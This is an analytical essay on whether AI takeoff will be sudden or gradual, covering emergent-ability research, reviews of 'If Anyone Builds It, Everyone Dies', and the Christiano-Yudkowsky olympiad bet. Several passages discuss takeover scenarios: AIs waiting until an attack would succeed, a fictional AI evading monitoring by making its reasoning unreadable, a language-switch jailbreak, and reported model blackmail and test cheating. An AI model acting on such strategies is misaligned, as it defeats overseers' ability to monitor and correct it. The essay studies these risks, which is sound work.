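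A person who actually draws the sharp line Kulveit describes between weak, harmless systems and strong, deadly ones claims much more, because such a line requires several abilities to change at about the same point. Kulveit plausibly explains how people come to draw it. They assume a jump in one critical variable and carry it over to the others, until they are thinking in categories instead of quantities. But they would need a separate argument for each further jump.

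His account of where the priors come from is weaker. He guesses that they reflect how people do mathematics, and compares them to a neural network trained on a lifetime of technical reasoning, which a single new observation hardly changes. His main example of this resistance to change is how little Christiano and Yudkowsky converged between 2018 and 2021, "despite the participants spending years in discussion". Bensinger replied that the two had talked a lot in those years but, as far as he knew, not about takeoff speeds. During the 2021 debate, evidence also changed Christiano's mind about how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the trend.

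A strong prior alone would not explain much stubbornness. Suppose someone starts at 99 to 1 in favour of continuity, and an observation is four times as likely if progress comes in jumps. Four such independent observations multiply the odds against continuity by 256, so the person should favour jumps by more than 2 to 1. People who never change their minds must disagree about how strongly the observations count. Kulveit partly recognizes this when he says that clever people reinterpret observations to fit their view. But if they can reinterpret any observation this way, they no longer hold a prior in the ordinary sense, since people are supposed to revise a prior when they get new evidence.

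Yudkowsky's 2013 case for an explosion itself assumed a kind of smoothness, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff a substantial probability, so the two also can't be neatly divided by a taste for smooth progress or sudden jumps. Kulveit may well be right that temperament influences which arguments people find natural, but this doesn't show that the arguments rest only on temperament.

### Abilities that seemed to appear all at once

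Kulveit mentions one new kind of objection to continuity, the jumps researchers had observed in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As scale increases, performance stays near random guessing and then rises sharply. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, while those with about 13 billion parameters or more did much better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but needed 68 billion.

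One of their examples is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example first, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a redesign. A forecaster who had extrapolated from GPT-3's flat results would have wrongly predicted continued failure.

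The critical size for an ability varies between models, though. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA and GPT-3 did not with 137 and 175 billion. They suggest better training data as one reason. These graphs also plot performance against scale rather than time. Developers often train several sizes of a model together, so the large version can have an ability that the small one lacks without any sudden advance in the field. Kulveit draws a similar distinction between calendar time and learning time, and thinks the jump to AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort.

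### The metric objection

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers had often created the jumps by their choice of score. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with the size of the model. If the test gives credit only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the score is the single-token probability raised to the power of the number of tokens.

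The same arithmetic applies to any task in which several steps must all succeed.

| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | almost 0 | about 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | about 693 |

When a system's accuracy on single steps improves from 80 to 95 to 99 percent, the gains get smaller each time, but measured on ten-step tasks, the system goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. On 100-step tasks, the system seems to barely improve until its accuracy per step is well above 95 percent.

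Small tests exaggerate the jump further. A model that gets each step right half the time completes ten steps about once in a thousand attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions and found that even the smaller GPT-3 models did arithmetic better than chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option first and none otherwise. The team also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by requiring several correct answers in a row.

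Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose steadily with model size, while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, since they couldn't use it to predict at what size the score would rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim less in their paper than its reputation suggests. They argue that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, but explicitly allow that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully explained away emergence.

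The power rule is also only an approximation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to show how modest gains on short tasks can produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish. They tested it by asking models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first step but had usually made at least one by the fifteenth. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

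Other data seem to point the opposite way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. In 2026 Ord withdrew this after concluding that the risk falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If agents have a step accuracy of 0.99 on half of all tasks and 0.80 on the other half, they complete 51 percent of ten-step tasks. A constant rate would then predict 26 percent at twenty steps, but the mixture gives 41 percent, even though the risk within each task never changes. The basic effect remains, but these findings make the size of the jump hard to calculate from accuracy on single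 steps.

### What later experiments found

By 2026, researchers had found sharp changes in performance that remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that the reported abilities disappear under a different metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who plotted performance against a model's average error in predicting its training text instead of against its size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once this error fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when they used continuous metrics.

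Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could do it and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. This split remained under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

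Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has about a 71 percent chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes from there on. The developer would then probably report a sudden ability and a critical size, although repeating the experiment could put the critical size somewhere else. The jump from one model to the next is real, but a smoothly changing probability produced it. A forecaster who knew that probability could give good odds for the next model but couldn't say whether it would succeed. Frontier developers can rarely afford to train the same model enough times to estimate the probability.

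Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the probability of success. Below a minimum size, no model could extend addition to longer numbers, and just above it, some could. Most models succeeded only at a much larger size, so someone looking at a single run at each size would usually miss the change.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the models for the cause of the jumps. They used copies of the Pythia language models saved during training, with ten random starting points for each model size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this rise varied between starting points, and larger models learned the task earlier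 on average.

The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. Some parts of the network had begun to attend to the previous occurrence of the sequence and copy what followed it. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the rise, that copy could do most of what the later one could. Since probability is a continuous score and the intervention identifies a cause, this is much better evidence of a real change than a graph of test results. But the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were tiny.

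*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some apparent jumps but not all, and that it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. Changes in behaviour and mechanism need not match. In one controlled experiment that the survey describes, many parts of a network gradually learned to copy a repeated pattern, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

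Sudden gains can also add up to smooth progress. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 skills, each all at once, on random days over a 1,000-day period. Its total rises by about one skill a day, which looks smooth. But a task that needs ten particular skills becomes possible only when the model has acquired the last of them, on average around day 909. The smooth total and the sudden success both describe the same model accurately.

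### Smooth measures and sudden effects

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number, for example, is much less useful than a correct one. So the metric objection doesn't show that AI progress is really smooth and only looks jumpy under a bad score, though it is often taken to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass mark as a threshold on a continuous score, and many real-world thresholds were not chosen by researchers.

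Suppose a firm earns $100 when an AI completes a ten-step job and loses $300 when it fails. The firm profits only if the AI succeeds more than 75 percent of the time, which requires an accuracy of about 97.2 percent per step. While accuracy rises from 80 to 97 percent, the firm has no reason to use the AI, but a small further gain makes it worth using for every job of this kind. If other firms face different costs, they will adopt it at different times, and the economy as a whole may change gradually. Christiano's argument that weaker systems will already be useful depends on this variation. It is less convincing where one threshold matters far more than the others, such as the point at which AI can do research without human help.

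The objection does offer a way to forecast some jumps. If accuracy per step follows a reliable trend and the number of steps is known, a forecaster can estimate when success on the whole task will rise sharply, even though the rise will surprise someone who follows only the success rate. The rocket engineers of the 1950s were following the underlying steps in this way when the ballistic missile broke the transatlantic record. But nobody may have such a trend to follow for an ability that depends on a discrete change inside the network, at a time that varies from run to run.

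The small jumps in language models are therefore some evidence that individual skills often arrive abruptly, but weak evidence for a prior favoring sudden takeoff. A model's overall error in predicting text usually falls smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly, and none of these experiments recorded a jump comparable to ten years of progress across AI. These jumps would be stronger evidence if takeoff depended on one missing skill, but a threshold argument would need evidence that it does.

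They also complicate Kulveit's plan to watch for warning signs. In some experiments, changes inside a network preceded the change in behaviour, so a developer might in principle predict an ability before it appears. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers found nearly all of this evidence in retrospect, by studying the finished mechanism and then looking for traces of it in earlier copies of the model. One predictive method gives small models extra training on a task and uses the results to forecast whether larger models will manage the task without that training. It has worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If developers quadrupled their computing power every year, the method would give them about a year's notice of a skill they had already thought to test for.

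## 2025: whether the argument for extinction needs a discontinuity

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which "it" means superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his *Book Review* that the thesis is conditional. If superintelligence is built with methods similar to today's, in a world similar to today's, Yudkowsky and Soares expect literally everyone to die. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees.

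The argument runs roughly as follows. Developers train AIs instead of designing them, so nobody can specify what a very capable AI will want. Almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power and remove people who might interfere. Developers must also get the AI's goals right on the first attempt, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

None of this mentions a sudden jump, but several reviewers thought the argument relied on one and that Yudkowsky and Soares had not defended that assumption. If the reviewers are right, Yudkowsky and Soares need to give evidence that AI progress will jump. If not, showing that progress is smooth would not refute their argument.

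### Where the reviewers saw a jump

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a book review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier looked for a defence of fast takeoff, meaning rapid and sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman ability on most intellectual tasks. She found two sentences about it in the book's introduction. According to the book, humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier infers that this claim must rest on a belief that present AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects that "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

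Her evidence for continuity is that AI has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that AIs have spent years in that range. This counts against his earlier view, but it is weaker evidence about what happens above human levels of ability.

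*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill at length. He thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years, but he sees no good argument for highly discontinuous progress. He objects that the authors skip the crucial period between current models and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. Each AI would help to align the next, much as Kulveit had proposed in 2022.

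In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence is "navigating the gap between before and after". The same post quotes the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who reads this sentence as implicitly assuming a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything below it.

The three object to slightly different things. Collier's fast takeoff is both fast and abrupt, MacAskill accepts the speed and rejects only the break in the trend, and Barak doubts that there is a sharp threshold for superintelligence. Speed alone could be a problem for MacAskill's plan. If developers need three months to train and check each AI in his chain, and the whole transition to superintelligence takes six months, the chain can include only two AIs, however smooth the progress.

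### A first test without a jump

In the first version of her review, Collier called an explosion of self-improvement "load-bearing for everything that follows". Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that such an explosion is at least somewhat likely but that the argument doesn't need it. In the story that takes up the middle of the book, an AI disempowers humanity before it can improve itself very much, and Harms says the authors wrote it that way on purpose. They don't need one AI to get far ahead of the others either. They also imagine thousands of superhuman AIs waiting until an attack would succeed.

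Harms's main point is that people get one shot at superintelligence because a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible, whether or not the AI differs much from its predecessors. If astronomers discovered a killer asteroid so late that there was time for only one attempt to deflect it, engineers would already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help, but they would still get only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone. Steven Adler makes a similar comparison with landing on Mars in his review of the book. Engineers can only approximate the conditions in tests until a spacecraft enters the Martian atmosphere, and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander seems to show how that can go wrong.

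A discontinuity in capability, the kind that AI Impacts counted, is therefore different from a discontinuity in consequences, where a small gain in capability greatly changes the outcome. Suppose that AI ability on some index rises by 1 percent a month, and that an AI can overcome every human defence once it reaches 200. At 199, an AI that tries to take over fails, and its developers shut it down and study what went wrong. Two weeks later its successor reaches 200 and succeeds, although the index has risen no faster than usual.

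Ordinary engineering has thresholds like this. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because cold had affected the rubber seals in a booster. A seal either holds back the hot gas or lets it through. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that some safety measures also create thresholds. These measures are meant to keep the world out of a dangerous state altogether. If they fail, the danger arrives all at once, and nobody has built up defences against milder versions of it. He suggests that defences could grow along with the models if weak ones spread early. How sharply the consequences change may therefore depend partly on policy.

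Harms is right that smooth progress in capability doesn't guarantee smooth consequences. But having only one shot doesn't determine the chance of missing. A team with good rockets and a year of rehearsals might have a 95 percent chance of deflecting the asteroid on the first attempt.

### How much weaker systems can teach

Collier conceded in a reply in the comments that she had considered several formulations, from fast takeoff to intelligence explosion, and had chosen the most extreme, which was not accurate. She still thinks the book's scenario needs a fairly radical discontinuity between the first generally intelligent AI and the systems before it. She thinks there is a strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe, though she does not claim that it will. In her view, the authors needed to answer that argument because they set out to show that no current plan can work.

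She also questioned the threshold in consequences. An AI capable of taking over the world can do so by definition, but this doesn't show that every misaligned superintelligence has that capability. Some steps in a takeover may depend on things that intelligence cannot replace, such as slow biological experiments, and the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that an AI could do without those experiments. Collier expects a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, including with help from AI.

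A wide range like this could provide warnings. Suppose five successive AIs would have a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 percent chance of succeeding if they tried to take over. If each tries as soon as it exists, humanity has about a 75 percent chance of surviving the first three attempts (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80), and would presumably take the danger seriously after that. But a patient AI would not try at 5 percent, and if all of them wait for a 90 percent chance, the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed. Harms considers something like this possible, because an AI that clearly cannot take over has no use for plans to do so. The first AI to scheme seriously might then also be the first dangerous one. Harms finds this hard to judge and does not base the argument on it.

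Harms and Collier agree that studying weaker AIs would help, but they disagree about how much. Collier takes Yudkowsky to consider current safety work irrelevant, whereas Harms says it is insufficient. Suppose the first AI able to take over would have a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if developers had learned nothing from earlier systems, and that four generations of weaker systems come before it. If the lessons from each generation halve the remaining risk, it falls to 6 percent. If they cut it by a third each time, it falls to 19 percent, and if they cut it by a tenth, to 62 percent. Developers get only one try in every case, but a jump that skipped the four generations would leave the risk at 95 percent. A discontinuity in capability can therefore still matter a great deal, even if Harms is right that there is only one try.

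In a comment on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), Soares predicts that people won't learn enough to get from the stage where "if we're wrong we'll learn a new lesson" to the stage where a mistake ends everything. He doubts that large amounts of mediocre AI labour add up to a solution, that finding a problem means being able to fix it, and that humans can tell when the AIs' research is on the right track. He also expects more basic failures. People used to say that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, but developers now train AIs on internet-connected servers.

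Soares describes this as a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several obstacles is enough to defeat a plan. Moderate probabilities for each obstacle can then combine into a high probability of failure. If three independent obstacles each have a 60 percent chance of defeating a plan, it fails 94 percent of the time, and if each has a 30 percent chance, it fails 66 percent of the time. The obstacles are probably not independent, though. A company careful enough to keep its AI off the internet is also more likely to notice when its research is going wrong, so the overall chance of failure is lower than this calculation implies.

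Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the same post, is more hopeful. Greenblatt thinks developers could probably align AIs that are only slightly better than humans at safety research, and that these could then align their successors. To illustrate how different the situation might be by then, Greenblatt imagined a million AIs that had each spent the equivalent of 100 years on the problem, or 100 million years of work in total. Another commenter, habryka, thought it very unlikely that developers would get so much work out of AIs without pausing or slowing down substantially first. Greenblatt's rough guess was that 2 million years of work, from 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, would remove most of the risk.

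Greenblatt acknowledged that the modelling was crude, had not properly analysed whether alignment could keep pace if developers devoted, say, 5 percent of their AI labour to it, and expected to end up with a higher estimate of the risk. This exchange is more useful than most of the dispute over the book because the two were trying to estimate what gradual progress would give people time to do. The answer depends more on speed than on continuity. AIs that think forty times as fast as humans would finish 20 years of work in six months, which is soon enough if takeoff lasts three years but too late if it lasts three months.

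### Sable's night

Collier and her critics also disagreed about whether the book's story contains a jump. In it, a company called Galvanic has an AI named Sable think for sixteen hours overnight. Collier describes an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape, and can take over the world within months. She points out that Sable deliberately modifies itself during training to become a better reasoner, which no earlier model in the story could do.

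A commenter replied that Sable's thoughts are not new. The authors write that AI models had considered how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and Sable is only the first able to carry out such a plan. Its abilities come from three technical advances by Galvanic's engineers. The commenter argued that real models have improved in much the same way, with tool use, training on problems with checkable answers and AI-generated training data all arriving within about one generation. Given current trends, the commenter rated the story at around the 80th percentile of strangeness.

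If the commenter's comparison is right, three large advances at once may be the usual pace in a fast-moving field, and Sable need not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. A self-modifying AI that far outperformed every predecessor would count as one.

Another commenter offered a better version of Collier's objection. During the night, Sable accumulates so many new ideas about how to think that its thoughts amount to a different language. Galvanic's monitoring tools stop working just as Sable becomes more capable, which is less likely to happen in a gradual story. The commenter also suggested a reply to this objection. An update could make an AI's reasoning unreadable, and so change the consequences abruptly, without making the AI any more capable. For example, a humourless overseer might follow everything an earnest model thinks, then miss the meaning completely once the model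 starts being sarcastic.

This answer works, but it makes the danger depend on particular monitoring tools. Collier argued that whether an AI can get around a safeguard depends on the details of both, and that a story cannot show that it always will. The book does contain some evidence that a safety measure can fail in a slightly different situation without any jump in ability. Developers trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. However, developers could notice this failure and work on it, which they could not do after a takeover.

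### From "might" to "will"

Buck Shlegeris, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends their book to general readers but rejects its thesis. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he complains that they move between a claim about AI built with techniques like today's and the unconditional claim in the book's title. To get from the narrower claim to the broader one, they must assume either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like the present one, perhaps because weaker AIs will have had little effect on it, or that the world will have changed a lot but the changes won't help. Shlegeris used to argue from the first assumption, before he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second and say almost nothing to defend it.

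The same complaint came up over an analogy in the book's online supplement, in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people trying to enslave dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once fully grown they will look at one another, nod, and roast their owners. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Shlegeris's comment that the people defending this analogy "constantly vacillate between" saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if AI capabilities increased gradually.

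A sudden jump in capability would explain why a dangerous behaviour first appears in a very powerful AI, since researchers would have no time to study weaker ones. Anyone who expects the same thing under gradual progress has to explain why researchers would not find signs of the behaviour in a slightly weaker model if they looked hard enough.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much rests on the gradual case. Suppose that superintelligence brings catastrophe with probability 0.95 if it arrives after a jump and 0.20 if it arrives gradually. If *j* is the chance of a jump, the overall probability is

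0.95 × *j* + 0.20 × (1 − *j*).

With a 30 percent chance of a jump, this comes to about 43 percent, which is alarming but far from certainty. The chance of a jump would have to exceed 93 percent to bring the total above 90 percent. Raising the danger of the gradual case has a much larger effect.

| Chance of a jump | Gradual case lethal with probability 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
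| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The chance of a jump has little effect on the probability of catastrophe in the last column, but a large effect in the first. In the first column, a forecaster would have to be almost sure of a jump to be almost sure of catastrophe.

Declining to assume smooth progress cannot provide that certainty. If someone who gives smooth progress no special weight puts the chance of a jump between 20 and 70 percent, the probabilities in the first column imply a chance of catastrophe between 35 and 73 percent. If she has no opinion at all about jumps, the chance of catastrophe lies anywhere from 20 to 95 percent, and she can't conclude that it is 95 percent. Her position therefore supports "everyone might die". To support "everyone dies", she would have to show that gradual progress is itself lethal, which is what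 Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, commenting on Raemon's post, understood the authors to be claiming a probability of extinction above 98 percent. If a jump had a 30 percent chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone, the gradual case would still need to be about 97 percent likely to do so to reach that figure. Nanda thought such confidence unreasonable on a subject so complex and poorly understood, but he called a probability above 20 percent highly defensible and sufficient for many of the book's conclusions.

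Bensinger makes a related argument in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He writes that it seems hard to be more than 90 percent confident in every assumption that a good outcome requires, so a race to superintelligence has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill answered that the book did not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin and that he was not arguing against one. That is true, though a 10 percent chance could still be a good reason to stop. Shlegeris would also support the weaker thesis that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that people should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from developers, and that developers are not on track to provide it. Someone who only refuses to assume smooth progress can accept all of this.

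### Whether anything could count against the theory

In November 2025 three founders of the AI company Mechanize attacked the book from another direction. One of them, Matthew Barnett, had written about continuous takeoff in 2019. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why anyone should expect a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that could destroy humanity. They point out that Microsoft is in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar range, where people can observe and correct problems. They also cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

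Harms's answer to Collier applies here too. People can practice on intermediate systems, but they don't get a second attempt at the first system that could take over. The GPT record is good evidence that developers can learn from one model and apply the lesson to the next. But all of those models were too weak to take over, so the record does not show whether the lessons will hold for one that could.

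More seriously, Barnett and colleagues charge that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone. They consider such suspicion implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and have explained each surprise afterwards as compatible with their views. Christiano had complained in 2021 about a similar lack of advance predictions.

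LessWrong user S.K. defended the book in a post titled *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without humans or seize power, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also thinks the most advanced models probably know when someone is testing them. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected on the Effective Altruism Forum to their demand for experiments. This reader argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do provoke it in a laboratory, people dismiss the result as artificial.

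S.K.'s explanation is reasonable, but it limits what can count as evidence. If the theory predicts that weak AIs will behave well for lack of opportunity, then their good behaviour is hardly evidence against it, and cannot support it either. Yudkowsky and Soares do claim support from present systems, however. Their supplement lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Suppose that such cases had a 90 percent chance of appearing if the theory is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing them multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5. Their absence would then have had a 10 percent chance if the theory is right and 40 percent if it is wrong, and would have cut the odds to a quarter. Anyone who counts the cases as support therefore has to accept that their absence would have been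 evidence against the theory.

Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If the theory does predict that, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. Both complaints could be fair only if the theory's authors changed its predictions along the way, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues suspect.

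The claim that gradual progress is lethal should be easier to test than the claim that AI will advance in a sudden jump, because it concerns what happens from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could record how many of the safety measures that worked on one model also work on its successor, and whether their monitoring tools keep working after a change in how the models reason. If 90 percent of the measures carried over each time, about two thirds would still work after four generations, whereas at 50 percent only one in sixteen would. Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics could say in advance which of these rates they expect.

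## 2025 and 2026: what forecasts and measurements have tested

Few claims in the takeoff dispute have come with both a probability and a deadline, but one bet on mathematics had both. In November 2021, soon after their long debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky compared forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, who try to solve six hard problems over two days. Christiano published the terms of the bet early the next year.

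### The olympiad bet

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano described a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, within the time limits, at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8 percent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. They staked no money. If Yudkowsky won, he would gain one "bit of epistemic credit", meaning his forecasts should count for twice as much relative to Christiano's as before.

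In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model sat two four-and-a-half-hour exams without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced a gold-medal result too. A commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, had promised to concede or claim victory based on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough of that year's questions fully correctly. One reader of Christiano's post thought at first that OpenAI's result did not yet meet the standard of the bet, but the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

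Yudkowsky's probability divided by Christiano's is 0.16/0.08, or 2, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. A commenter thought a factor of 2 was far too strong, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

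Yudkowsky had also expected to lose, with a probability of 84 percent. Others gave the actual outcome a higher probability than either he or Christiano did. One commenter gave it 30 percent, and the price on Manifold stood at 58 percent until a trader who considered this much too high bet it down to 40. Forty percent is 2.5 times Yudkowsky's probability and 5 times Christiano's. The result is better evidence that both of them underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics than that one of them understood takeoff.

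Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling. That would multiply the odds by about 2.3, from 3:7 to even. He gave a gold medal an 8 percent chance overall, so the update is right if the chance was about 13 percent in a world heading for a hard takeoff and 6 percent in any other.

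The source of that difference is hard to see, since Christiano also wrote that the bet hardly bore on the main points in dispute. Olympiad mathematics had almost no trend to extrapolate. Investment in automated theorem proving had been low, so a surprise there would not contradict his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. OpenAI credited the gold to a general reasoning model, not to methods made for the contest. Companies were spending heavily on such models, so the result is somewhat more relevant to crowded fields than he had anticipated.

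The medal came quickly, but it was not much of a jump either. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published before the contest, points out that Google's specialized AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that solving the easy and medium problems of 2025 was mainly a gain in reliability. The models failed that year's one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard.

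None of the three readings of "I expect a discontinuity" implied a particular probability here. A threshold argument implies no distinctive forecast for an ability so far below the threshold, and Yudkowsky's 16 percent came from general judgment. Someone who merely withheld confidence in smooth progress had no forecast to score. Christiano had good reason to wish for more bets. A person who starts at 10 percent for a sudden takeoff would need four independent results, each twice as likely if takeoff will be sudden as if it won't, to go above 50 percent.

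In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered another bet, giving a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation makes the economy grow by more than 10 percent a year. Four such years would raise output by at least 46 percent, so this condition is easier to meet than his original test, a doubling in four years. But Yudkowsky could collect only once the end looked close, for example after a year of 50 percent growth following a year of less than 10 percent. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying".

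### Fast takeoff without a break in the trend

Even a much larger set of bets on jumps would not have covered a very fast takeoff without a jump. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presents the best-known model of such a takeoff. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the money spent on training, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of human tasks, including the research that improves chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

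The two most important inputs are the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive work and the factor by which it exceeds the compute needed to automate the first 20 percent. Davidson's best guess for that factor was about 10,000, or four tenfold increases. Suppose that the first tenfold increase takes a year, and that each further one takes 20 percent less time because AI is doing more of the research. The four increases then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, or almost three years in all. That happens to match Davidson's median result, though his model is much more complicated. For example, it limits how much cheap AI labour can achieve while some tasks still need people.

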